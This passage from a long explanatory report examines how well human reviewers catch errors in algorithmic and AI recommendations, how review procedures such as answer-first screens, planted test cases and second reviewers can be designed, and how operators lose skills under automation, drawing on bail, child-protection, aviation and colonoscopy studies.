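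This is good news for armies, though it does not prove that military training made the difference. The cadets volunteered, took the survey three years after the public did, and knew more about AI. In combat, they will also face conditions that no online task can reproduce. The experiment could not test whether they would miss something the AI failed to flag, because whenever the AI was available, it gave advice.

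Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of rounds, almost the same as the public's 45.1%, and conclude that both groups were too reluctant to listen. The cadets' figure may be misleading. The paper says that the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer in all 516 rounds it analysed. But 236 cadets playing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in about 44% of them, would have had only about 519 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The 516 therefore probably include many rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI, where keeping a right answer would not mean rejecting advice.

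### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement is explained by whether people knew something that the machine did not. Allegheny's workers had the phone call and the full records, including the history that the faulty tool had missed. People looking at birds could see details that the AI misread, but those looking at fake hotel reviews seem to have had nothing useful to add.

But extra information helps only if the reviewer knows which facts matter, and how much. Every bail judge could see facts that the algorithm ignored, and most of them used those facts badly.

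How well people catch errors also depends on how often the software makes them. A 2016 review of earlier research, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the software was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. So although better software makes fewer mistakes, reviewers probably catch a smaller share of them. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. A real targeting system with that record would be useless, so the experiments may not show how soldiers would treat one that was nearly always right.

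People also need feedback to learn when to disagree. Participants in the aircraft experiments got feedback only in practice rounds, which included no advice, so they could not learn how reliable the adviser was. Bail judges may well hear about it when someone they released commits a crime, but no one can tell them that a person they detained would have stayed out of trouble. This could help explain why some judges became so much stricter after seeing one release go wrong.

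Public scrutiny is a poor substitute for feedback on accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants changed little, so the judges were probably avoiding blame more than correcting errors.

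### Do the results apply to language models?

Most of these experiments used software that produces a score or picks from a short list. Language models can draft a case summary, an argument for a decision and the letter, so a reviewer may be checking a very different kind of output.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence. It is an automated review of experiments with generative AI that updates itself as new studies appear, and by 26 October 2026 it covered 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller set of results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

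The similarity is striking because almost none of the studies were in the 2024 analysis. But AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. The averages also combine accuracy with speed and creative quality, so an agency cannot use them to estimate what share of errors a caseworker would catch in benefit decisions drafted by a chatbot.

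In the 2024 analysis, showing people an explanation of the AI's answer made no clear difference, but that finding already looks less secure. In the newer studies, people gained more from AI when its answers came with explanations, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that something else about those experiments could be responsible. They also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task than when both did all of it.

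The Allegheny result may be harder to repeat with a language model. Those workers caught errors by comparing a bare score with the original records. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that if the tool had also displayed the facts behind the score, some workers might have trusted the display and stopped looking at the records. Reviewers would be more tempted to rely on a fluent summary of a case file. If the model leaves out a payslip, the summary may still read well, and a reviewer who reads nothing else cannot notice the omission.

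Better models also change which past results are relevant. In 2020 people could still beat the software at many of the tasks researchers chose, and human review helped in those tasks. As models overtake people at more tasks, more reviewers will be like the people judging hotel reviews. These reviewers can still be useful if they have information about the case that the model lacks, such as what a claimant said on the telephone.

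### When one kind of error costs more

Agencies rarely see all errors as equally bad, although the example so far has counted them equally. Suppose that the 1,000 recommendations are all to stop a family's benefit. A wrong recommendation cuts off an eligible family, while a wrong override keeps paying a family that should get nothing. If cutting off an eligible family is ten times as bad, the 50 original errors count as 500 units of harm. After review, the 30 remaining errors count as 300 and the 28 new ones as 28, for a total of about 328. Review therefore raises the number of errors from 50 to about 58 but reduces the harm by about a third.

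Now suppose that the same reviewer, with the same skill, checks recommendations that are all to investigate possible child abuse. A wrong recommendation leads to an unnecessary visit, while a wrong override could leave a child in danger. If a wrong override is ten times as bad, the reviewer raises the total harm from 50 to about 315, because the errors they add are more harmful than the ones they correct.

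The condition for useful review becomes

k × c × e > f × (1 − e)

where k is the cost of one of the software's errors divided by the cost of one of the reviewer's. With the numbers above, review is worthwhile once k is more than about 1.4. An agency that isn't sure of the exact costs may therefore still be able to tell which side of the line it is on.

A child-protection office could reasonably want more review of recommendations to close a case than of recommendations to investigate. That would also match the strengths of the workers in Allegheny, who were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high.

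In some work, human intervention is the main danger. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches them from a carrier, because correcting the computer by hand makes a crash more likely. Kahn (2025) uses this example in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* to argue that simply putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. She is right about the launch, but few benefit decisions are that urgent.

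Bail is harder because people disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is. Angelova and colleagues didn't have to decide how many needless detentions are justified to prevent one crime, because they compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate. A city that changes its rules must make that choice. Judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. But because the algorithm recommended release in about 84% of cases, those overrides produced roughly 3,800 harsher decisions and about 3,300 more lenient ones. If the city thinks jailing someone needlessly is the worse mistake, it should worry most about the 3,800 harsher decisions.

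## How can a review procedure make human judgement count?

Most of the bail judges made outcomes worse when they overruled the algorithm, while the hotline workers in Allegheny County noticed many faulty scores. An agency can't easily change how well its reviewers reason, but it controls what they see and in what order, how many cases they get, and what happens to them when they disagree.

### Judging before seeing the answer

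A reviewer who reads "suspend" at the top of a file may look mainly for reasons to suspend. One remedy is to require reviewers to record their own view before they see the software's recommendation. This is a simple example of what psychologists call a cognitive forcing function, a device that makes people think before they settle on an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes others used in medicine and aviation, including checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

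*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea online and analysed the answers of 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others faced one of three kinds of forcing: they answered first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click to see it. The table gives the results for picking the right ingredient.

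| | No AI | Advice with explanation | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Forcing made almost no difference to the overall share of right answers. Judging by the averages, when the AI was right, people were right about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, so forcing may have made them more sceptical of good advice too. The three kinds of forcing did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people answer first over making them wait 30 seconds.

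Having officials answer before they see the recommendation also lets an auditor see when the software changed a decision, for example from "continue payment" to "suspend". It adds a few minutes per file and causes some irritation. Agencies shouldn't choose a screen by asking staff which one they like, because participants who trusted the AI more were also more likely to follow it when it was wrong.

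### Showing evidence and uncertainty

An explanation can help a reviewer spot bad reasoning, but it can also make a bad answer more convincing. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites experiments by Bansal, Jacobs and their colleagues in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. Lai and Tan found the same effect with explanations that had no basis in how the algorithm worked. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people were worse at detecting a model's errors when they could see how it worked. Results from newer experiments with generative AI seem more favourable to explanations, so the question is still open.

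Background knowledge about the task may help a little. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looked for defects in video games. When the AI had misjudged the scene, testers were right 32.2% of the time without the AI, 20.3% with it, and 27.4% with both the AI and extra background knowledge.

Independent evidence, such as a wage record, is probably more useful to a benefits office than an explanation of the flag. In the Leeds case, "She left 12 weeks ago and has not returned" is an accurate explanation of the flag, and it would have persuaded most reviewers to suspend the payment.

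The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) also recommends that software display its confidence level. In the meal experiment, however, participants who saw a warning whenever the AI's confidence was low did no better than those who saw only an explanation.

### Giving reasons for agreement

Some American agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval when an official overrides an algorithm, but not when the official follows it. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes ten minutes of paperwork, a reviewer who rejects six recommendations loses an hour and soon learns to reject fewer.

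Requiring a short reason either way removes that incentive. In its audit guidance, *Human review*, the British regulator ICO asks organisations to log the reasons for overrides and what reviewers considered in their final decisions. At a minute per file, writing reasons for 300 files a day would take five hours.

Requiring reviewers to explain in writing why they agree with the software may help, but this is unproven. Green includes written justification for overrides among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate, and reasons for agreement need testing just as much. Reviewers could paste the same sentence into every file. An agency can make that harder by asking for one specific fact that supports the decision and did not come from the software.

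### Fewer cases, chosen with care

The EDPS checklist calls for a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during review, and breaks after distressing or high-stakes decisions. An agency that caps workload also needs to decide what happens to the cases above the cap. If payments stop automatically when nobody has read the file in time, the cap protects reviewers from overwork, but families still lose their payments without human review.

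Agencies can also send people only the cases where the software's output is uncertain, which reviewers may prefer. In workshops that Faas and colleagues ran, participants disliked checking every answer but were more positive about concentrating on borderline answers and the AI's known weaknesses.

But software can be confident and wrong, as it could easily have been in the Leeds case. The manager who barely looked at the "red" job applicants took the same risk. It is safer to choose cases for review by how much harm an error would do, and to add a random sample of those where the software is confident. If 2% of its confident recommendations are wrong and staff check 20 of them a day, they will come across an error about every two and a half days.

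### A second reviewer

The EDPS checklist recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with serious effects on people, with a formal way to settle disagreements. If two reviewers each catch 55% of the software's errors, and their misses are independent, together they catch about 80%. The second review may add almost nothing if the second reviewer can see that a colleague has already approved the file, or if both reviewers lack the same wage record.

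Forensic laboratories can keep second opinions independent through "blind verification", in which a second analyst examines the evidence without knowing what the first one found. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) introduced it in its firearms section.

An experiment with AI reviewers also suggests that different reviewers miss different things. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Human reviewers might miss more of the same errors as each other, particularly if they had the same training.

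A second reviewer roughly doubles the cost of review and leads to more mistaken objections. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 3% of good recommendations and either can block a decision, the pair will block nearly 6% of good recommendations. Agencies should therefore reserve second reviews for the most serious decisions, and have a third person settle disagreements.

### Protecting people who disagree

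None of these measures will help much if disagreeing damages a reviewer's career. The ICO advises organisations to give staff the authority, incentives and support to override a system. The EDPS goes further and wants operators to have "stop-the-line" authority, the power to halt the whole system without reprisal if they suspect a general fault. With that authority, a caseworker who found three wage records in one morning could have stopped every suspension instead of only three.

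A manager who reverses a refusal should have to give written reasons, and appraisals should not count overrides. A target for more overrides would be as harmful as a target for fewer, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting good recommendations. These protections let some careless or prejudiced overrides through. The ICO recommends a process for reviewing decisions again in case there is "one rogue human reviewer".

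### Why a low override rate proves little

Suppose two offices each override 10 of 1,000 software recommendations. In the first, the software makes 11 mistakes and reviewers catch 10. In the second, it makes 100 mistakes, and reviewers catch 8 and reject 2 good recommendations. Both offices report an override rate of 1%, so that rate alone doesn't show how well reviewers protect people from the software's mistakes.

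The override rate, o, depends on the software's error rate (e), the share of errors that reviewers catch (c) and the share of good recommendations that they wrongly reject (f):

o = c × e + f × (1 − e)

An auditor who knows only o can't work out the other three. A high rate is just as ambiguous, since it could come from bad software or bad reviewers. According to Green, several official guidance documents treat frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. Frequent agreement is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the decision is automated.

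### Planted errors

An agency can measure c directly by slipping cases with known answers into reviewers' ordinary work. A manager might take a closed case in which a family proved it was eligible, change the names, attach a recommendation to suspend, and leave the proof where a careful reviewer would find it. The manager removes the case before anyone acts on it, so no family is at risk.

Suppose the reviewers refuse to suspend in 22 of 40 such cases, a catch rate of 55%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 40% to 69%. (If many offices calculated intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.) The result is too imprecise to rank individual reviewers, but it is enough to reject both the claim that they catch nearly everything and the suspicion that they approve everything unread. Narrowing the margin to about five percentage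 points either way would take about 380 planted cases, which eight reviewers could complete in a year at one each a week.

The office also needs to know f, so it should include cases in which the recommendation is known to be right. It can then estimate how often the software is wrong on real cases:

e = (o − f) ÷ (c − f)

If reviewers override 5% of all recommendations, catch 55% of the bad ones and wrongly reject 2% of the good ones, the software's error rate is about 5.7%. If the true catch rate were anywhere between 40% and 69%, the error rate would be between about 4.5% and 7.9%. This estimate is valid only if reviewers treat planted cases as they treat real ones.

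Houston's crime laboratory shows that staff can be tested without noticing. In most crime laboratories, analysts know when they are taking a test. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) reported that, by November 2016, analysts in five of its sections did not know whether a case was real or a test. Between 2015 and 2018, Houston's analysts completed 901 blind test cases and recognised only 51 as tests. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes how the programme produces statistics from everyday casework in six disciplines.

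Test results are useful only if somebody studies them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes a similar test for American airport security staff, in which software adds pictures of guns or explosives to X-ray images of real bags. In 2016 the GAO reported that some airports had not submitted their results as required, and that officials did not systematically analyse the results for national trends.

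Planted errors must also resemble real ones. In Litvak's experiment, every AI system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions from the paper. A missing payslip may likewise be much harder to notice than a wrong date, and an office that plants only wrong dates would then overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. Litvak also did not count false alarms, so a system that flagged nearly everything could have scored well.

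Regulators have begun to recommend such tests. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. The EDPS wants agencies to inject anomalies regularly, as long as this does not harm individuals or the reviewers' work. It also wants them to record how accurately and quickly staff respond.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all three approaches have two flaws.

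People mostly can't do what human oversight policies expect of them. They follow an algorithm's bad advice, reject its good advice and give more weight to whatever it emphasises. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

The other flaw is that, if oversight does not work, a rule requiring it makes a faulty system look safe, so the agency can adopt a system that it would otherwise have had to fix or reject. The rule also shifts blame to lower-level staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong face-recognition match, the police chief and the technology suppliers, who had put the system into use, blamed the investigators. In Green's view, better reviewers could make the problem worse, because they would make it harder to argue against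 a system that should not exist.

He proposes that an agency should have to pass two stages before it uses an algorithm in a high-stakes decision.

1. Justification. The agency reports in writing why the algorithm is suitable. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, the report considers how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If people will oversee it, the agency must show that they can, first in experiments with members of the public and then with its own staff. It must also plan how to monitor them later.
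2. Approval. The agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body reviews it. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

Until an agency proves otherwise, everyone should assume that its human oversight does not work.

### Replies to Green

The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from a randomised trial in a Colorado county's child protection service. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave teams of social workers a risk score for a random selection of 4,681 reports about families. Using the score was voluntary, and workers consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions. The teams investigated about as many families with the tool as without it, but chose them better. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in the group with the tool.

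Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They could not test this directly because letting the algorithm decide was legally and practically impossible. They suggest that the workers succeeded because they had information the algorithm lacked and discussed each case in teams of about five. Records of those discussions suggest that the score drew attention to other facts, such as recent changes in a family.

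This weakens Green's claim that oversight generally fails, but supports his demand that every agency show its procedure works. He wants that evidence before adoption, whereas the county got it by using the tool on real families. A small randomised trial seems a sensible compromise, because a discussion among five colleagues about a child they might have to visit would be hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

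*Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) argues that an AI's unreliability does not by itself justify human oversight, because someone must still show that people would improve the result. This supports Green, but the same test applies to his proposal that agencies keep decisions with people while gathering evidence, since people alone may decide less well than people and AI together.

Human involvement can also have purposes other than accuracy. *Better Together*, an article on fairness under the EU's AI Act, calls it a "normative and political choice" that society might still make even if machines could do the job. One such purpose is to give the claimant a hearing, but an official who has a minute per file neither hears the claimant nor makes the decision more accurate.

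Approval by politicians may fail too. Ministers wanted Robodebt, so a report to them might have changed little. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) warns that a parliament that examines oversight only once a session is reviewing a historical record. Proof also applies only to the procedure that the agency tested. HMRC dropped the wage check after its pilot, so even a perfect pilot would not have justified the system that families faced.

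Green is right that the agency should have to prove that its human review works. The agency has the records, chooses the caseload and can plant errors to test reviewers, while a claimant can do none of these things. The EDPS similarly concludes that if a system needs frequent intervention to avoid harm, the agency should fix it before putting it into use.

### Appeal and audit

An appeal brings in a human after the decision and lets the person affected supply facts that no reviewer had. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that people who suffer a system's effects often neither run it nor authorised it, so they need their own channels for being notified, raising a challenge and obtaining a remedy.

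But an appeal only helps people who make one. Suppose an office wrongly suspends payments to 100 families, 20 appeal and 18 win. The appeals process looks excellent because 90% of appeals succeed, but 82 families are still without their money. EU law similarly lets online platforms remove posts automatically but requires them to have qualified staff handle complaints. Verfassungsblog (2025) considers it unclear whether such late review corrects enough errors.

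Two rules would make appeals more useful. Payments should continue until somebody decides the appeal, unless there is strong evidence of fraud. When an appeal reveals a general fault, the agency should look for everyone else it affected. Australia's welfare department did the opposite with Robodebt.

An audit can find people who never complained. The EDPS checklist suggests examining a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, with both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. If a fault affects 1% of decisions, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example. The auditor still has to recognise the fault, and is more likely to do so after deciding each case afresh before looking at the original outcome. Audits come too late for the families in the sample, so they are mainly useful for changing how the office handles later cases.

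### One benefits office, redesigned

In the imagined office where one reviewer faces 300 flagged claims a day, 30 of them wrongly flagged, about 26 eligible families lose their payments each day.

The office starts by adding an automatic wage check to the software, writing to each family and waiting a month for a reply. Suppose these steps clear 30 flags a day, 20 of them wrong. That leaves 270 files, and 10 of those have a wrong recommendation.

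Reviewers now get 15 minutes per file, which is 12 for reading and three for writing. Each can handle 30 a day, so the office employs 11 people and has room for 330 reviews:

- 270 flagged claims;
- 30 ordinary claims that the software did not flag;
- 27 second reviews, for families with no other income;
- 3 planted errors.

The ordinary claims are mixed in because a reviewer who sees only flagged files already knows what the software recommends. Most files are still flagged, so a reviewer can guess that any given file probably was, but the ordinary claims also help to reveal cases that the software misses.

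A reviewer first opens the evidence, including the family's reply, and chooses whether to continue the payment, suspend it or ask for more information. The software's recommendation appears only after the reviewer has chosen. The reviewer can then change the decision, and writes down the fact that settled it whether or not they agree with the software. Second reviewers don't see the first reviewer's answer. Any reviewer can halt all suspensions, and a senior official must respond the same day.

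In the first three weeks, reviewers catch 22 of 40 planted errors. Most of the 18 misses involve a document that was absent from the file, so the office adds a list of records it searched for but did not find. Reviewers catch 30 of the next 40. An improvement of that size could still be luck, so the office keeps tracking how many planted errors reviewers catch.

Even at the original 55%, only four or five eligible families a day would lose their payments, compared with 26 before. If reviewers reject 3% of good recommendations, the office will also keep paying about eight ineligible families a day. Suppose each reviewer costs £50,000 a year and each correct suspension saves £500. The 11 reviewers then cost about £2,500 a working day, while about 250 correct suspensions save £125,000.

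Families who appeal keep their payments until an official who has not previously seen the case decides the appeal. Every quarter, the director publishes the catch rate, which is the share of about 165 planted errors that reviewers caught, with a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points. If the rate falls below 50%, she must stop all suspensions until the office has found out why.

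## How do people lose the skills they need to override a machine?

The reviewers in the redesigned benefits office read about 30 files a day, so they get plenty of practice at judging claims. Many operators get very little, because they step in only when the machine fails. Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work. Unlike automation bias, which affects people while the software is running, deskilling matters most when the software is off or wrong and somebody has to manage without it.

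### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), is the best-known account of the problem. It mainly covers industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers often automate because they think human operators are unreliable, but can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. This leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when something unusual happens.

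Operators used to learn how the plant behaved by doing the routine work that the machine now does. When they have to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, but they have had less practice.

Watching the machine is a poor substitute for that practice. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators write down the readings may not keep them attentive, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller may also compensate for a growing fault until it no longer can, so the operator takes over when the plant is already in a bad state.

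The argument depends on operators rarely having to take over. Bainbridge accepts that operators who deal with frequent alarms get a lot of experience. She suggests that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

### Four losses

Bainbridge's paper describes several problems that are worth separating, because they develop at different speeds.

Operators may lose their manual skill after years of only watching a machine control a process. An experienced operator can bring the process to a new level in a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and then overcorrects. An expert who is out of practice may perform like a beginner, and may also be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction.

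**Diagnostic skill** is the ability to work out what has gone wrong and what to do about it. People acquire the knowledge it requires only by trying things and seeing the results, and that knowledge fades when they don't use it. Written procedures help, but they can't cover every fault.

Even an expert can lack **awareness of the current situation**. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Somebody who takes over in an emergency may have only seconds to do the same.

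**The supply of new experts.** "Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) raised the concern that automated plants were relying on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. Suppose everyone in an office has done the job without software, but a tenth of the staff leave each year and none of their replacements learns to do it that way. After 10 years only about 35% of the staff will ever have done the job unaided, and after 20 years about 12%. The office's results might look fine throughout, because the software is doing most of the work.

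A benefits office could stop producing experts without anyone deciding to end their training. New caseworkers used to learn on easy claims. If software now handles those, recruits may have to start with claims that would have puzzled a colleague with ten years' experience.

### Once in 250 working days

An operator who supervises 200 cases a day and must take over in one of every 50,000 will do so about once every 250 working days, or roughly once a year. If these cases arrive at random, there is a 37% chance that a year will pass without one. If there are five equally common kinds of failure, the operator will see each kind about once every five years. Before automation, the same person might have handled about 9,000 cases a year by hand.

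A more reliable machine needs fewer takeovers but gives the operator less practice. The table shows how these effects could combine. The percentages in the last column are invented.

| Cases that need a takeover | How often one operator meets one | Takeovers per million cases | Takeovers the operator gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | Every 25 working days | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| 1 in 10,000 | Every 50 working days | 100 | 30 (30%) |
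| 1 in 50,000 | Every 250 working days | 20 | 10 (50%) |

On these numbers, halving the machine's failures makes the overall result worse, because the operator's performance declines faster than the machine improves. Cutting the failures to a tenth improves the result, even though the operator gets half the takeovers wrong. Deskilling is therefore not always a good reason to reject a better machine. But an agency that counts only the machine's failures could easily miss that its operators' declining performance is making the overall result worse.

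If the whole system goes down, people have to handle every case. At 12 minutes each, even a fully skilled caseworker could handle only 37 of the day's 200 cases. An agency that plans to rely on its staff during an outage needs enough caseworkers, and they need the right skills.

### Pilots who lost track of where they were

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and researchers can test them safely in simulators. Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots to fly with different amounts of automation (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, but only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the system that shows them how to steer turned off.

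The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. While approaching the airport area, they strayed from an assigned altitude in 1 of 48 cases with the autopilot on and in 5 of 48 when they flew by hand without guidance. Speed errors rose from 4 of 48 to 7 of 48. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The pilots had much more trouble when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Only one of the 16 finished the test without a significant error. Four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the published minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Nearly all could still operate the old radio navigation equipment, but they struggled to keep track of where the aircraft was and what they had to do next.

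The researchers also secretly disabled some warnings and gave the pilots faulty instruments. When one altimeter was wrong, all 16 pilots noticed a problem. But five didn't check the other altimeters, which were working, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude.

About every two minutes during normal flight, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their skills if they actively follow what the computer is doing. That is plausible, but the correlation between mind-wandering and errors is imprecise with only 16 people, and some pilots may be less attentive with or without automation.

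A more basic limitation is that nobody had given these pilots the same test before they started using automation, so the study shows which skills were weak but not that automation weakened them. Its results fit a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots and then stopped them flying for four months. The pilots' control of the aircraft held up well, but they got significantly worse at remembering procedures and at other mental skills.

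Reasoning skills seem to fade faster than manual skills. This is a problem for government offices, because caseworkers and judges rely mostly on reasoning and use almost no manual skill.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 shows how several of these problems can combine in a few minutes. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 1 June 2009. In its final report, the BEA, France's air accident investigator, used the flight recorders to reconstruct how the pilots took over from the autopilot. Times are in Coordinated Universal Time.

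1. At about 2:02 a.m. the captain left the cockpit for a rest, with two co-pilots in charge.
2. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the readings had become unreliable. The flight computers also switched to a mode with less protection against stalling. (In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.)
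3. One co-pilot took the controls and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 and lost speed.
4. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. Recovery required lowering the nose, but the co-pilot kept pulling it up.
5. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected. The aircraft was now falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.
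6. At 2:14:28 the recordings ended as the aircraft hit the Atlantic. All 228 people on board died.

The original fault, inconsistent airspeed readings, lasted less than a minute. The co-pilot's control movements were too large for that altitude, a failure of manual skill. The crew also failed at diagnosis, as they never recognised the stall and did not follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The captain had to make sense of an emergency whose beginning he had missed.

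The BEA found that the co-pilots had never received training at high altitude in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed, so it would be slightly misleading to say that they had lost these skills. This gap had not mattered before that night because automation normally did that flying.

The aircraft's design also contributed. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers treated the data as invalid and the stall warning stopped. It started again when the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to cause the warning. That might have confused a better-trained pilot too. Crews on other flights had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and landed safely, so the accident is evidence of how a takeover can fail, but not of how often takeovers fail.

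Casner and colleagues created a similar fault by blocking the simulator's airspeed sensors. Of the 16 pilots, 15 let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, and all but one of the 16 eventually worked out what was wrong, but half set off the warning at least four times. The pilots were expecting a test, and most had probably heard of Air France 447.

### Doctors working without their software

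During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Colonoscopy is useful for studying deskilling because a laboratory can check what the doctor finds.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

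Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that heavier workloads could explain the fall in detection. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose their skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits.

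Other figures in the study are also reasons for caution. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still less than the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. If the software helps at all, then probably either the patients or the working conditions had changed, or the doctors had become so inattentive that the software couldn't make up for it. The fall in detection without AI was also largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, as would happen if those rates were partly luck. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything, and they call for randomised trials.

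*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is a rougher measure than counting those that found an adenoma.

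| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after using AI differed significantly from its results before. A rough calculation from the experienced doctors' totals puts the change between a fall of about 5 percentage points and a rise of about 3, so a fall as large as the one in Poland looks unlikely. The true range is somewhat wider because each doctor did many examinations. However, the experienced doctors had gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and one of them did only 14 examinations in the last phase.

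Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that the effect might disappear once they stop. A third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) by Okumura and colleagues, makes this explanation less convincing. It describes a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. An analysis of 4,712 examinations found no decline in detection in the rooms without AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered one centre and that developers of the software were on the research team. Three years of ordinary practice might also have made up for any harm.

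Together, the three studies don't show that using AI generally makes doctors worse at working without it. The Polish result is still a good reason to keep checking, especially because the fall appeared so quickly.

### Learning with a language model

Unlike the Polish study, controlled experiments with language models can randomly assign who gets help. Liu and colleagues, in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), gave 354 people fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant that would give the answer on request. They then removed the assistant without warning and set everyone the same three problems. People who had been using the assistant did worse and were less persistent.

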